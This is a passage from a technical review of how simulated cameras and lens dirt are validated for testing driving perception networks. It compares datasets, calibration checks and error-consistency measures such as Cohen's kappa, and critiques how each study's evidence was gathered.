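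Small errors matter more with large tiles in borderline cases. A pixel map that places the edge of a splash slightly wrong mislabels only a thin strip of pixels, but the same error can make a whole tile wrong if it is 48% clear and 52% opaque. The networks were also designed for different purposes. Das and colleagues designed theirs for a low-power computer in a car, with an output stage that runs about ten times faster than a comparable segmentation stage.

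A fair comparison would train both networks on the 4,503 public images and test them on the other 497. The tester would convert FPNet's pixel map into coverage per tile and compare the two networks' coverage errors. The 6.6-point difference doesn't show which network would be more accurate.

### Repairing the labels

The 2021 study by Uřičář and colleagues tried to repair soiling labels automatically. The method gathers several imperfect labels for each image and lets a network find a compromise:

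1. Collect nine candidate labels for each image: the human polygons and eight versions from networks that already know the task.
2. Train a new network that receives the image and all nine candidates. Each time, choose one candidate at random as the correct answer.
3. Train a second network of the same design. This time, choose the candidate closest to the answer of the network from step 2. The second network's output is the repaired label.

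Random choice keeps the network from learning patterns peculiar to any one candidate. But the networks that produced the other eight candidates were trained on soiling images from *WoodScape*, so a mistake that annotators make regularly could appear in all nine candidates and remain after the repair.

To test the result, Uřičář and colleagues divided 20,000 private images into training, validation and test sets. They trained the same segmentation network once on human labels and once on repaired ones. The table gives the network's mIoU in per cent.

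| Labels used for the test | Trained on human labels | Trained on repaired labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65.3 | 66.1 |
| Repaired | 74.9 | 80.3 |
| Only pixels where both agree | 64.3 | 67.4 |

The 80.3% figure is partly circular. A network produced the repaired labels, and another network may predict them easily because both make similar simplifications. The gain was less than one point when measured against human labels.

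Better evidence comes from three annotation experts, who each compared the two labels for 280 images. On average they preferred the repaired label in 42.7% of cases and the human label in 14.6%, and saw no difference in the rest. The repair helps more often than it harms, but someone still has to check the repaired labels before using them as dirt shapes in a simulator.

Simulators can also fail to use the information in good labels. The haze effect in *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) treats all the dirty classes alike, so it renders even opaque mud as a blur through which a detector may still recognise a lorry.

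### Real dirt with a clean twin

Uricar, Ulicny and colleagues (2019), in *Desoiling Dataset*, recorded more than 40 fisheye videos of about a minute each, in clean and soiled versions, to measure how much dirt harms perception and to train programs that remove it. Their own program improved road detection by 5% and the detection of lanes and kerbs by 3%. Where such pairs have no scene labels, a tester can run a strong detector on the clean video and use its boxes as labels, as Sayed and Brostow did for blurred photographs. This measures the effect of the dirt, but the test omits any object that the detector misses in the clean video.

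How the dirt gets onto the lens matters too. *I Can See Clearly Now* used two cameras side by side and dripped water onto one of them. *SoilingNet* objects that slow dripping doesn't reproduce real rain, which hits a lens hard and splashes.

Other image pairs are suited to testing the optics. For *Seeing through Unclear Glass*, Li and Cao (2025) put dirt, raindrops, muddy water or small particles on one of two identical glass plates and kept the other clean. With the camera on a tripod, they photographed motionless scenes through each plate in turn, placing it 3 to 12 centimetres in front of the lens. Both plates refract light equally, so the two pictures line up. Dividing one picture by the other, in linear light, gives a rough map of the light that the dirt blocks, though scattered light makes the dirt look more transparent than it is.

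These maps don't transfer directly to a car. One of the two cameras had an 85-millimetre lens, whose opening is more than 10 millimetres wide even at f/8, compared with 2 millimetres in the earlier example of a car lens. The same splash at the same distance therefore looks much blurrier through it. *SIDL* (Choi, Park and Kim, 2025) provides photographs taken through dirty smartphone lenses, also for training programs that restore the picture.

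### Mud at four distances

In *CLP*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) combine images taken through real dirt with matching clean images and scene labels. They built a holder that keeps a glass plate 0, 1, 3 or 5 centimetres in front of a phone's lens. The gap mimics the space between a lens and its protective cover, which differs from camera to camera. They splashed the plates with mud, sprayed them with water or fogged them with steam.

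*CLP* photographed each static scene without glass, through clean glass and through dirty glass. Four annotators labelled the pictures taken without glass, using 114 classes across the dataset. The other pictures of each scene use the same labels, so nobody had to label objects they couldn't see. The supplement to *CLP* reports that points in the pictures taken through clean glass were on average 0.25 pixels from their expected place. Clean glass changed the mIoU of four segmentation networks by at most 0.6 points, so nearly all of the loss in mIoU through dirty glass comes from the dirt.

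The paper's image counts are inconsistent. The introduction gives 4,800 degraded images, calculated as 600 × 2 × 4. The benchmark description gives 300 scenes with nine pictures each: one without glass and, at each of the four distances, one through clean glass and one through dirty glass. That makes 2,700 pictures, of which 1,200 show dirt. Even with 600 scenes, only 2,400 pictures would show dirt, because the factor of 2 also counts the pictures through clean glass. The smaller count is probably right, since the supplement reports alignment checks on at most 240 pictures through clean glass per distance, which matches the 240 training scenes in a set of 300. In late May 2026, the project page still had placeholders for the number of images and the download link.

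The table gives the mIoU in per cent for two networks. Park and colleagues trained Mask2Former on labelled pictures with every kind of dirt at every distance. They trained SoMA only on pictures without glass, so its results better indicate how a model performs when its training data contained no dirt.

| Gap | Mask2Former, clean glass | Mask2Former, water | Mask2Former, condensation | Mask2Former, mud | SoMA, mud |
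|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 41.1 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 36.1 |
| 1 cm | 40.2 | 39.4 | 33.6 | 23.8 | 33.5 |
| 3 cm | 40.6 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 25.2 |
| 5 cm | 40.3 | 37.4 | 32.5 | 17.3 | 22.5 |

Both networks lost more than a third of their score behind muddy glass as the gap between the glass and the lens grew from 0 to 5 centimetres. Water had little effect on the scores at any distance, and condensation lowered Mask2Former's score most when the glass touched the lens.

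Park and colleagues conclude that the position and coverage of the dirt often matter more than its distance from the camera. They base this on PSNR, not on a network's errors. The experiment also can't separate distance from coverage, because moving the plate changes both. A phone camera with a 70-degree field of view sees a strip of glass about 1.4 centimetres wide at a distance of 1 centimetre and 7 centimetres wide at 5 centimetres. As the plate moves away, more splashes come into view, and each becomes smaller, sharper and darker in the middle. Separating the two effects would require measuring the opaque share of every picture and comparing pictures in which it is equal.

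The scores are also less precise than they look. There are 60 test scenes, each with only one kind of dirt, so if the kinds are evenly divided, about 20 scenes show mud. The mud and clean columns may also cover different scenes, whereas the scores at different distances cover the same ones. In the version of the paper on the project's website, SAM, another segmentation network, has exactly the same scores as two other methods, so some of those rows must be wrong.

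Cleaning the pictures with a restoration network before segmentation hardly helped. The better of two networks raised Mask2Former's average over all conditions from 33.4% to 33.6%.

### What a simulator can learn from each dataset

| Dataset | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| *WoodScape* | The shape, size and position of simulated dirt, and whether a soiling detector reacts to it as it does to real dirt | Missed objects, or the exact share of light that gets through |
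| *Desoiling Dataset* | How a detector's output changes on soiled fisheye video | Objects that the detector misses in both versions |
| Li and Cao's pairs | The light that dirt blocks and scatters at each pixel | Missed objects, or the blur of dirt on a small car lens |
| *CLP* | Segmentation errors behind real dirt, and the effect of the gap | Moving traffic, fisheye lenses, or dirt that changes over time |

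*CLP* allows a particularly demanding test of a simulator because it shows the same dirty plate at several distances. A tester could estimate the dirt from the picture at 5 centimetres, which shows the largest part of the glass, and have the simulator predict the pictures at 3 and 1 centimetres. Running a segmentation network on the predicted and the real pictures would then show whether it makes the same mistakes on both. A simulator that pastes a fixed overlay would fail because the overlay would not change with distance.

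## Measuring whether a simulated camera matches a real one

Running the same network on a real picture and a simulated one is a strict test of a simulator. *CLP* would make this test possible for dirt. Most published checks are easier to pass. They compare simulated and real cameras at four levels, and a good match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next.

| Level | What the tester compares | What a good match can miss |
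|---|---|---|
| Components | Noise curve, sharpness, colour and distortion, each on a test chart | Parts nobody measured, and the way the parts affect each other |
| Pixels | A real and a simulated image of the same scene | Small differences that change a network's answer |
| Average scores | Recall, AP or mIoU on real and simulated images | Different errors that add up to the same score |
| Individual errors | Whether the model misses the same objects in both images | Objects so difficult that any camera would lose them |

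### The Stanford Cornell box

Lyu, Goossens and colleagues at Stanford University (2022) made the most thorough check of components in *Validation of Physics-Based Image Systems Simulation With 3-D Scenes*. They built a Cornell box, a small open-fronted room with one red and one green wall, which graphics researchers have long used to compare renderings with reality. They measured the lamp's spectrum and the walls' colours, photographed the box with a Google Pixel 4a, and simulated the same scene with the ISET tools. They compared unprocessed sensor values because the phone's ISP is proprietary.

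The lens design was secret too. The manufacturer's "black box" model gives the path of a ray as it leaves the lens but doesn't show the glass elements inside. Lyu and colleagues traced 128,561 rays through this model and fitted polynomials that predict where each ray comes out and in which direction.

The comparison used summary measurements because the real and simulated images were not expected to match pixel by pixel. The objects and the camera were never in exactly the same positions, and the simulated lamp lit the scene more evenly than the real one.

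| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Spread of green values in 500 evenly lit patches | Rises with brightness in nearly the same way |
| Sharpness | Slanted edges at 0.3 and 0.5 metres, with the focus on each in turn | Agrees within a few per cent |
| Colour | 24 patches under 3 lights from 8 camera positions, 576 comparisons in all | Close match after corrections |
| Fall-off of light, 3 millimetres from the sensor's centre | Even illumination | 60% loss in simulation, about 70% in reality |

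They also estimated the sensor's gain by a version of the photon transfer method and came within 1.8% of the manufacturer's value.

The clearest mismatch is in how light falls off away from the centre of the image. Pixels 3 millimetres from the centre received 40% of the central light in simulation but only 30% in reality, so a simulated night test would give them a photon signal-to-noise ratio about 15% too high. Lyu and colleagues suspect the cause is the microlenses, tiny lenses on top of the pixels, which their model left out. They used the measured fall-off from then on. The published colour sensitivities did not match the phone either, so the team adjusted these using a matrix fitted to photographs of a colour chart. The final colour match therefore shows that a corrected simulation can reproduce this phone, but is weaker evidence that a simulation built from data sheets alone could.

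Unlike a flat chart, the box also tests whether the simulation captures the effect of light bouncing off coloured walls. This light tinted a row of grey patches, whose green values were 1.08 times their red values near the red wall and 1.28 times near the green one. The simulation followed this change after a single brightness adjustment, needed because the real chart was slightly tilted.

A defect can go unnoticed even in a good noise curve. In the earlier example, a row offset of 1 electron raises the total spread only from 3 to 3.2 electrons, but it causes visible stripes in the dark.

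A pixel mismatch can come from the simulated scene rather than the simulated camera. Jungerman and colleagues compared a thermal camera with its simulation as a mug was being filled with hot tea, and the average error was 7.6% of the mug's heating range. They had not measured the room temperature, which affects how fast the mug cools.

### NVIDIA's calibration and colour checks

In *Validating NVIDIA DRIVE Sim Camera Models*, NVIDIA describes tests of its own driving simulator, DRIVE Sim. Engineers filmed charts with a test car's 12 cameras and used a calibration program to work out each camera's position, direction and lens distortion. They used these results to rebuild the room where they had filmed in the simulator, then ran the same program on the simulated images.

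The camera positions agreed to within 3 centimetres. The lens curves differed by at most 0.58% of the field of view, which would be 1.1 degrees for a 190-degree fisheye lens. Chart corners lay an average of 1.4 pixels from their positions in the real images, or 1.62 pixels with faster, real-time rendering. NVIDIA accepts an error of up to 2 pixels when it calibrates real cameras. NVIDIA reports the error in camera direction as 0.4 degrees in the text but 0.041 degrees in the summary of the real-time results. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, these errors would shift the image by 7 and 0.7 pixels respectively.

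This method uses the same calibration program on real and simulated images, so an error that the program makes on both would cancel out. NVIDIA points out that comparing chart corners depends less on the program.

To compare colour, the engineers photographed a chart of 24 patches and rendered it under the same light. They scaled all the values relative to one patch, which removes any error in overall brightness or white balance, and found that the real and simulated values were similar. They also calculated ΔE, a measure of how different two colours look to a person, but acknowledge that its effect on a neural network remains to be tested.

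NVIDIA notes that no standard defines an acceptable error for a simulated sensor. This is still a problem in an active field. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a 2026 survey, counts 56 studies on camera perception. NVIDIA's results are useful to anyone who needs objects to appear in the right place, but they don't cover noise, blur or clipping, so they offer little support for tests that simulate camera defects.

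### Equal scores for different reasons

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch research institute TNO compared the detector YOLOv8's average scores on five KITTI drives with its scores on Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of the same drives. The table gives the results for the larger of two versions of the detector, with the real figure first. A box needed an IoU of only 0.25 to count as correct.

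| Scene | AP | Vehicles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded city street | 0.75 / 0.63 | 12% / 32% | 3,028 / 913 |
| Road with a busy intersection | 0.50 / 0.50 | 33% / 33% | 1,099 / 524 |
| Intersection, camera mostly still | 0.63 / 0.66 | 21% / 20% | 571 / 211 |
| Forest road | 0.86 / 0.88 | 8% / 6% | 1,022 / 267 |
| Motorway | 0.65 / 0.60 | 21% / 33% | 4,551 / 1,915 |

In the second scene, AP and the share of missed vehicles agree between the simulated and real images, but the real images produced twice as many false alarms. Extra false alarms can leave AP almost unchanged if their confidence is low, because AP is calculated from detections ranked by confidence and these come last.

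Many of the false alarms were real cars without labels. The people labeling the photographs had skipped some partly hidden cars, whereas the virtual dataset's automatic labels include cars that a person can barely see. The virtual copy also left out some vehicles. In one frame of the forest road, the photograph shows at least five cars and the simulation shows three. Part of the difference between the scores therefore comes from the labels and the scene, and would remain even with a perfect simulated camera.

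Fokkinga and colleagues also built their own simulation of an intersection in Eindhoven, with vehicles placed at random along the lanes.

| Condition | AP, real | AP, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Rainy day | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Dry night | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Rainy night | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The simulation closely matched the real camera on the rainy night, but it got the separate effects of rain and darkness wrong. With the real camera, neither rain nor darkness alone did much harm, and the score fell clearly only when it rained at night. In the simulation, darkness alone lowered the score and rain made almost no difference. A match in one condition can come from two errors that cancel, so it isn't evidence that the simulation will match in other conditions.

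All these comparisons needed labelled real images, which simulation is supposed to make unnecessary. To find a check that needs no labels, Fokkinga and colleagues tested whether the detector's confidence changes with distance in the same way in simulated and real images. The curves fitted poorly, explaining as little as 3% of the variation in the simulated intersection. They warned that nobody had yet found a way to validate simulated data without real datasets. Two years later, in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) still found far less research on testing with synthetic images than on training with them.

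Making simulated images more realistic can lead to a worse choice of detector. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives in a virtual copy of two South Korean city districts. They took three 3D detectors trained on real images and tested each on the real frames, the renderings, and versions of the renderings that an image generator had made to look like photographs. The scores are mAP in per cent.

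| Detector | Real | Rendered | Rendered, then made photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The generator brought the images closer to the real frames, raising PSNR from 9.1 to 12.1 decibels, and improved every score. But PETR, which led DETR3D by 7 points on real images, scored below it on the photorealistic ones. The camera accounts for only part of the low scores, because the real and simulated vehicles overlapped with an average IoU of just 0.60.

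### Twenty misses each, four in common

Suppose a detector is tested on images of the same 100 objects from a real camera and its simulation, both with the same defect. It misses 20 objects in each set, so recall, the share of objects found, is 80% for both, but only four objects are missed in both sets.

| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the real camera | 64 | 16 |
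| Missed with the real camera | 16 | 4 |

The simulated and real systems each miss 20 objects, but only four objects are missed by both, about as many as chance would give. The simulation predicts how often the detector fails but not which objects it misses. An engineer who investigates the 20 simulated failures would spend time on 16 objects that the real system detects, and would overlook 16 of its actual failures.

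The detector does the same thing in both images for 68 of the 100 objects, which sounds better than it is. Chance alone gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa to compare the errors of neural networks and people, and called the result error consistency. *LAION-C* (2025) explains that a value of 0 means two observers agree no more often than their accuracies predict. In the example, kappa is 0. If 16 of the 20 misses were the same, the agreement would be 92% and kappa would be 0.75.

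A hundred objects are too few for a precise answer. If the misses in simulation and reality were unrelated, they would still overlap on four objects, give or take 1.6, so an overlap of six would be only weak evidence that they are related. Kappa also cannot reach 1 when the two accuracies differ, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows. If the detector missed 40 objects in simulation, including all 20 that it misses in reality, kappa would be only 0.55. The four counts are therefore worth reporting alongside kappa.

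Kappa can also overstate how well a simulation matches a real camera. Suppose 10 of the 100 objects are so small that the detector misses them through any camera, and the other 10 misses in each set are unrelated. About 11 misses then coincide and κ is 0.44, although the simulated defect predicts the real defect's effects no better than chance. A fairer test considers only the objects that the detector finds in both the real and simulated clean images, and compares which of these it misses when each defect is present.

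### Fidelity defined by the system under test

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, build the perception model into the definition of fidelity. They call a synthetic image faithful if it differs by less than a chosen limit from some real image of the same scenario. The difference can be in any of four things:

- the pixel values
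- the network's internal responses
- the network's output
- the part of the output that matters for safety

Similar pixels guarantee similar outputs only if the network tolerates every pixel change of that size. Many networks don't, since specially chosen changes too small for a person to see can alter their outputs. The safety-aware version allows some visible faults. For example, a car driving slowly doesn't need to detect a pedestrian 200 metres away, so the simulator can draw that pedestrian badly.

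To measure safety-aware fidelity, Cheng and colleagues run a detector on a real image and its synthetic version and count the relevant objects it finds in only one of the two. They ignore objects below a certain size, assuming they are far away, which they admit is a simplification. In one example with six nearby cars, the detector found four in the photograph. In the synthetic version, it found the two it had missed but missed one it had found. The total rose by only one car, but three predictions were inconsistent.

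Cheng and colleagues made four synthetic versions of each of 90 KITTI photographs. One imitates the look of the driving simulator CARLA. For two others, an image generator redrew the photograph, once from its outlines and once from its depth map. For the fourth, ChatGPT described the photograph in words and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a new picture from the description. DALL-E 3 could not reliably keep the number and positions of the vehicles, so they could not match objects one by one and compared only the rate of missed nearby objects.

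They then tuned the other three versions to each of three detectors. They varied contrast, brightness and sharpness from 0.8 to 1.2 times the original in steps of 0.1, and kept whichever of the 125 combinations gave the fewest inconsistent predictions. The table gives the lowest and highest counts.

| Synthetic version | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA style | 105–123 | 215–244 | 105–130 |
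| From outlines | 216–231 | 475–512 | 107–117 |
| From depth | 230–240 | 592–610 | 240–256 |

Tuning made at most a 19% difference between the worst and best settings, and the choice of generator usually mattered far more. The best settings also depended on the detector. For the CARLA-style images, FCOS gave its most consistent results when contrast was raised by 20%, and SSD300 when it was lowered by 20%. These settings can't both match the real camera's contrast, so the search is probably compensating for some other mismatch, which could stop working if the exposure or the detector changes. Engineers who have measured their camera's noise and sharpness should keep those values fixed and tune only what they could not measure.

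Cheng and colleagues used the same 90 pairs to choose the settings and to score them, so the lowest of the 125 counts is partly due to luck. The counts also aren't corrected for chance, so a detector that finds nothing in either image would have no inconsistent predictions.

Other work also supports the idea that fidelity depends on the model. In *NeuroNCAP* (2024), the driving model UniAD detected objects practically as well on rendered images as on real ones, while the results of another model, VAD, differed by about 3 points between the same two sets of images. Pixel measures still have some use. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) varied the rendering of street scenes and found that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS correlated clearly with how closely a detector's results on rendered images matched its results on real ones.

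### Paired errors in work from 2026

In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) rebuilt 53 rendered images of a car's interior in a real car, with three volunteers, a doll for the baby and real luggage. A model that answers questions about images reported on 12 features of each scene, such as the seat belt. For 89% of the features, the model was right in both the rendered and real images or wrong in both.

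They conclude that simulation can be a reliable proxy for early testing, but the 89% is not corrected for chance. A model that was right 94% of the time on each set, with unrelated errors, would also reach 89%. The specific failures are more informative because an engineer can check them in a real car. The model often failed on luggage half hidden behind the front seats and on a black belt over a black shirt.

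*SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared a robot arm with its simulated copy. The arm succeeded in 61% of real trials and 45% of simulated ones, and the same tasks tended to be hard in both. Paired trials had the same outcome 66% of the time, compared with about 49% expected by chance. When both trials in a pair failed, they failed in the same way 47% of the time, which is weak agreement after correcting for chance (κ = 0.17). The real and simulated arms ran separately trained control programs, and the objects were in different positions, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the camera.

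A model can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in three driving networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, a program searches for a small change that shifts the network's output by a set amount. The pixels it changes show what the output depends on. The paper compares maps of these pixels between KITTI photographs and versions that ten image generators redrew in the style of Virtual KITTI 2.

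On 60 pairs from scenes not used to train the generators, agreement between the outputs barely predicted agreement between the maps. The rank correlations were −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. Noise may partly explain this, because two ways of computing the maps ranked the generators differently for steering and lane lines. Tuning the generators to make the maps agree brought no significant gain.

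Their results also show that a generator can match its target images more closely yet reproduce the network's output less accurately. With the generator that came closest to its target images, at an SSIM of 0.59, the network marked a drivable area that overlapped the one in the real photograph with an IoU of 0.38. With a generator whose pictures had plainly failed, at an SSIM of 0.25, the IoU was 0.58. Perhaps the network marks a typical road shape when it can't interpret the picture, which is often roughly right.

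Exact pairs are hard to make, so Elmquist and his co-authors avoid them with the contextualised performance difference, which compares a model's performance on real and simulated images with similar content. Where pairs do exist, a second real photograph of each scene would provide a useful baseline, because detectors change their answers even between two frames of a motionless scene. If a detector's misses on two real photographs agree with a κ of 0.8, a simulation that reaches 0.75 is about as good as can be expected, but the same 0.75 would leave room for improvement if the real photographs agreed at 0.95.

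## How much camera fidelity changes the failures found

Engineers can make a simulated camera more faithful one part at a time, and each part takes measurement and computing time. A lens model needs photographs of a test chart, a noise model needs dark frames, and an ISP model needs settings that the manufacturer may keep secret. Only some of this work visibly changes the results, such as which objects a detector misses. To find out which parts matter, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *Synthetic image generation for robot simulation*, changed one part of a simulation at a time and measured how a perception model responded.

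### Cones in a laboratory

The researchers' robot is a one-sixth-scale model car that drives around a course lined with red and green cones. They measured the positions of the camera and the cones with a motion-capture system and rebuilt the laboratory in Chrono, a physics simulator. The basic version of the simulation had 20 lamps, a shiny floor, the real lens's distortion and the colour cast of the real photographs, but no image noise. They trained a small detector, YOLOv5 Nano, on the real photographs and further copies of it on each version of the simulation.

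To compare the detector's behaviour on two sets of images, they used the contextualised performance difference. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, define it as follows:

1. Choose a cone in the real images and cut out a patch of fixed size around it.
2. Find every patch, real or simulated, whose labelled areas overlap with those of the first patch by at least a chosen amount. These patches show similar cones in similar surroundings.
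3. Run the detector and note the IoU between its box and the true box for the cone at the centre of each patch. A missed cone counts as 0.
4. Calculate the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated IoU values. For two lists of equal length, this means sorting both and averaging the differences between values of the same rank.
5. Repeat this for every cone and average the distances.

Suppose five real patches give IoUs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0, and five simulated ones give 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.80. The differences are 0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.80, so the distance, which is their average, is 0.19. The average excludes cones that have no counterpart in the other set, and the method lists those separately.

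Leaving out lens distortion did the most harm. The detector trained on real photographs then behaved much less like it did in reality, probably because cones near the edge of the image had the wrong shape. This omission is common. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), fast simulators such as Gazebo Classic use an ideal pinhole camera, which has no distortion. But modelling the distortion exactly hardly mattered. A simpler lens model with a single parameter came slightly closer to reality than the calibrated one. In their preprint, Elmquist and colleagues suggest that the simpler model made the cones narrower and so hid small errors in their 3D shape. Lighting the scene with one lamp instead of 20 also brought the results slightly closer to reality.

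White balance mattered most in training. The real camera's photographs had a colour cast, and a detector trained on simulated images without it behaved very differently on real images. Noise, demosaicing and the number of rays per pixel made little difference. Elmquist and colleagues compared the noisy and demosaiced versions only with the basic simulation, because neither imitated the real camera.

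The largest improvement came from EPE-GAN, an image generator that redraws rendered pictures in the style of real photographs. For almost all the other versions, the behaviour of a detector trained in simulation differed between simulated images and real photographs by 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Elmquist and colleagues consider that difference too large to trust such a detector.

### City streets

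The second experiment used a segmentation network, with Cityscapes as the real images and GTAV, a set of 24,966 frames from a computer game, as the simulation. EPE-GAN again brought the simulation closest to reality. Among the simpler changes, matching the average colours of Cityscapes helped most, and also matching the brightness didn't help further. Adding noise or lens distortion made the game frames slightly less similar to Cityscapes, as measured by the network trained on real streets. The distortion curve came from the laboratory robot's camera, so this result isn't evidence against modelling distortion.

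Elmquist and colleagues conclude that the appearance of the scene matters more than any part of the camera they varied. The EPE-GAN results don't quite prove this, because EPE-GAN was trained on real photographs. It probably reproduces their colours, contrast and softness as well as the look of the asphalt and trees, so some of its advantage may come from imitating the camera.

A more physically based scene model can also be less realistic. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) compared two models of how light reflects off the ground, using simulated copies of real photographs of imitation lunar terrain. One was a general-purpose computer graphics model and the other was Hapke's model, which planetary scientists use for lunar soil. Chen and Negrut paired each rock in a photograph with its simulated copy and averaged the difference in a detector's IoU. With a detector trained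 on real photographs, the difference was 0.23 for the general model and 0.32 for Hapke's. With a detector trained on images rendered with the general model, switching to Hapke's changed the IoU by only 0.05, while switching to real photographs changed it by 0.38. The choice of reflection model evidently mattered less than something else that both simulations lacked.

### Weak noise and average scores

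The finding that noise hardly matters applies to a narrow set of conditions. The real images in both experiments had almost no noise left after processing and shrinking. The simulated noise was Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness levels. The night exposure in the earlier example had about 9 levels of noise in its mid-tones and roughly twice that in the shadows.

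The street test is harsher than it looks if the noise was added after the images were shrunk. Cityscapes images are 2,048 pixels wide, and the network received them at 957, so 2.5 levels of noise at the smaller size correspond to about 5 levels of independent noise at full size. That is still well below the noise in the night example, and the added noise had none of the soft blotches that denoising leaves behind.

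Rare failures barely affect the measure, either. Suppose a detector finds every simulated cone with an IoU of 0.9 and does the same on real cones, except that it misses one in a hundred. The distance between the two sets is then 0.009. A second simulation that makes every box slightly too wide, lowering the IoU from 0.9 to 0.85, has a distance of 0.05. The measure would rate the second simulation over five times worse, although only the first hides a failure that could cause a crash. Because the method compares distributions and not individual objects, it also can't show whether the same cones were missed in both sets.

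In the preprint, Elmquist and colleagues conclude that realistic noise would be unlikely to change their results. In the journal version, they add that anyone with another application or algorithm would have to check this again. The journal version is safer to rely on because they studied what a working camera needs in good light, and read noise matters far more at night.

### When the camera settings don't match

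Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Generalization*, make a stronger case for modelling the camera in detail. They trained the detector Mask R-CNN from scratch on sets of about 3,000 street images and tested it on images from other cameras. The table gives average precision for cars at an IoU of 0.5. BDD contains images from many cameras, and ISETAuto is the group's simulation.

| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD | Tested on Cityscapes |
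|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| BDD | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Cityscapes | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| ISETAuto (simulated) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Synscapes (simulated) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| SYNTHIA (simulated) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A detector trained on ISETAuto did almost as well on KITTI as one trained on real images from Cityscapes, and better on BDD. The gap between this simulation and a real camera is therefore about as large as the gap between two real cameras. Some of each gap comes from differences other than the cameras. For instance, KITTI has no labels for cars less than 25 pixels high, so a detector trained on KITTI misses many of the small cars that are labeled in the other datasets.

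Liu and colleagues isolated the camera's effect by rendering one set of streets and varying the simulated sensor. Changing the colour filters had almost no effect. Detectors trained on raw images from a monochrome, an ordinary colour or a red-and-clear sensor all scored 0.79 on each other's images. Changing the bit depth between training and testing mattered far more. A detector for monochrome images scored 0.79 when trained and tested at the same depth, whether 8 or 10 bits, but 0.62 when trained at 8 and tested at 10, and 0.72 when trained at 10 and tested at 8. Few people would notice the difference between those images. The larger numbers in a 10-bit file could account for some of the loss if they reached the network without rescaling.

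Demosaicing made no difference to the cone detector, but it raised this detector's score on 8-bit colour images from 0.38 to 0.80. With 10 bits, the detector did equally well on raw and demosaiced images. Demosaicing adds no information, so the network must have had trouble learning from coarse raw values, and more training might have solved the problem.

The tone curve also mattered when it differed between training and testing. The group's earlier exposure study had shown that a detector can learn to work with almost any gamma curve. In the later experiment, detectors tolerated a change in the curve's exponent from 0.2 to 0.3 but did poorly with larger differences, such as between 0.1 and 0.3. A tester who applies the wrong tone curve to a simulated dark image may therefore blame the darkness for a failure the curve caused.

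Metering changed the score even when the training and test images were metered the same way. A detector trained and tested on images metered near the centre scored 0.79. On images with the exposure set by the brightest part of the whole frame, it scored 0.71, and training a detector on those images gave the same score. They probably lacked the detail needed to find the darkest cars.

These detectors were trained on images from only one simulated camera. Commercial detectors are trained on more varied images and are probably less sensitive to camera changes. Molloy and colleagues found that training on varied ISP settings reduced this sensitivity for small objects. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the sensor changes with real hardware. Still, the results contradict a general rule that only large-scale features of an image matter.

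### Better training images can make worse tests

When Carlson and colleagues combined five simulated sensor effects, a detector's average precision on real KITTI photographs rose by 7 points. That experiment could not show which effect had helped, but they also trained detectors with one effect at a time, using 2,975 images from Virtual KITTI.

| Effect added to the training images | Average precision for cars on KITTI (%) |
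|---|---|
| None | 54.6 |
| Exposure changes | 57.4 |
| Colour shift | 58.6 |
| Noise | 58.6 |
| Blur | 59.7 |
| Colour fringes | 61.1 |
| All five | 61.9 |

The colour fringes helped most, although their constant shift makes them the least realistic of the five effects. Perhaps they made the detector rely less on aligned colours at the edges of cars. With GTAV images, the fringes added only 2 points and the full set of effects added 4, so the benefit also depends on the rendering.

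The small set with all five effects scored higher than the full Virtual KITTI collection of about 21,000 images without them, which scored 58.3%. Adding plain Gaussian noise to the full collection lowered its score to 57.0%. That result can't be fairly compared with the photon noise result to judge the noise models, because the photon noise run used the small set.

Carlson and colleagues widened the range of each effect step by step and kept the range that gave the best score and still looked realistic. They did not measure the strength of the effects on a camera. Their method is sensible for training a detector, but it would defeat the purpose of a test, because the tester would be choosing the defect by how well the detector performs. *Sensor Transfer* (2018) comes closer to imitating a camera by learning the strength of the same kinds of effect from a set of real images, but it also evaluates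 the result by how much training on the altered images improves detection.

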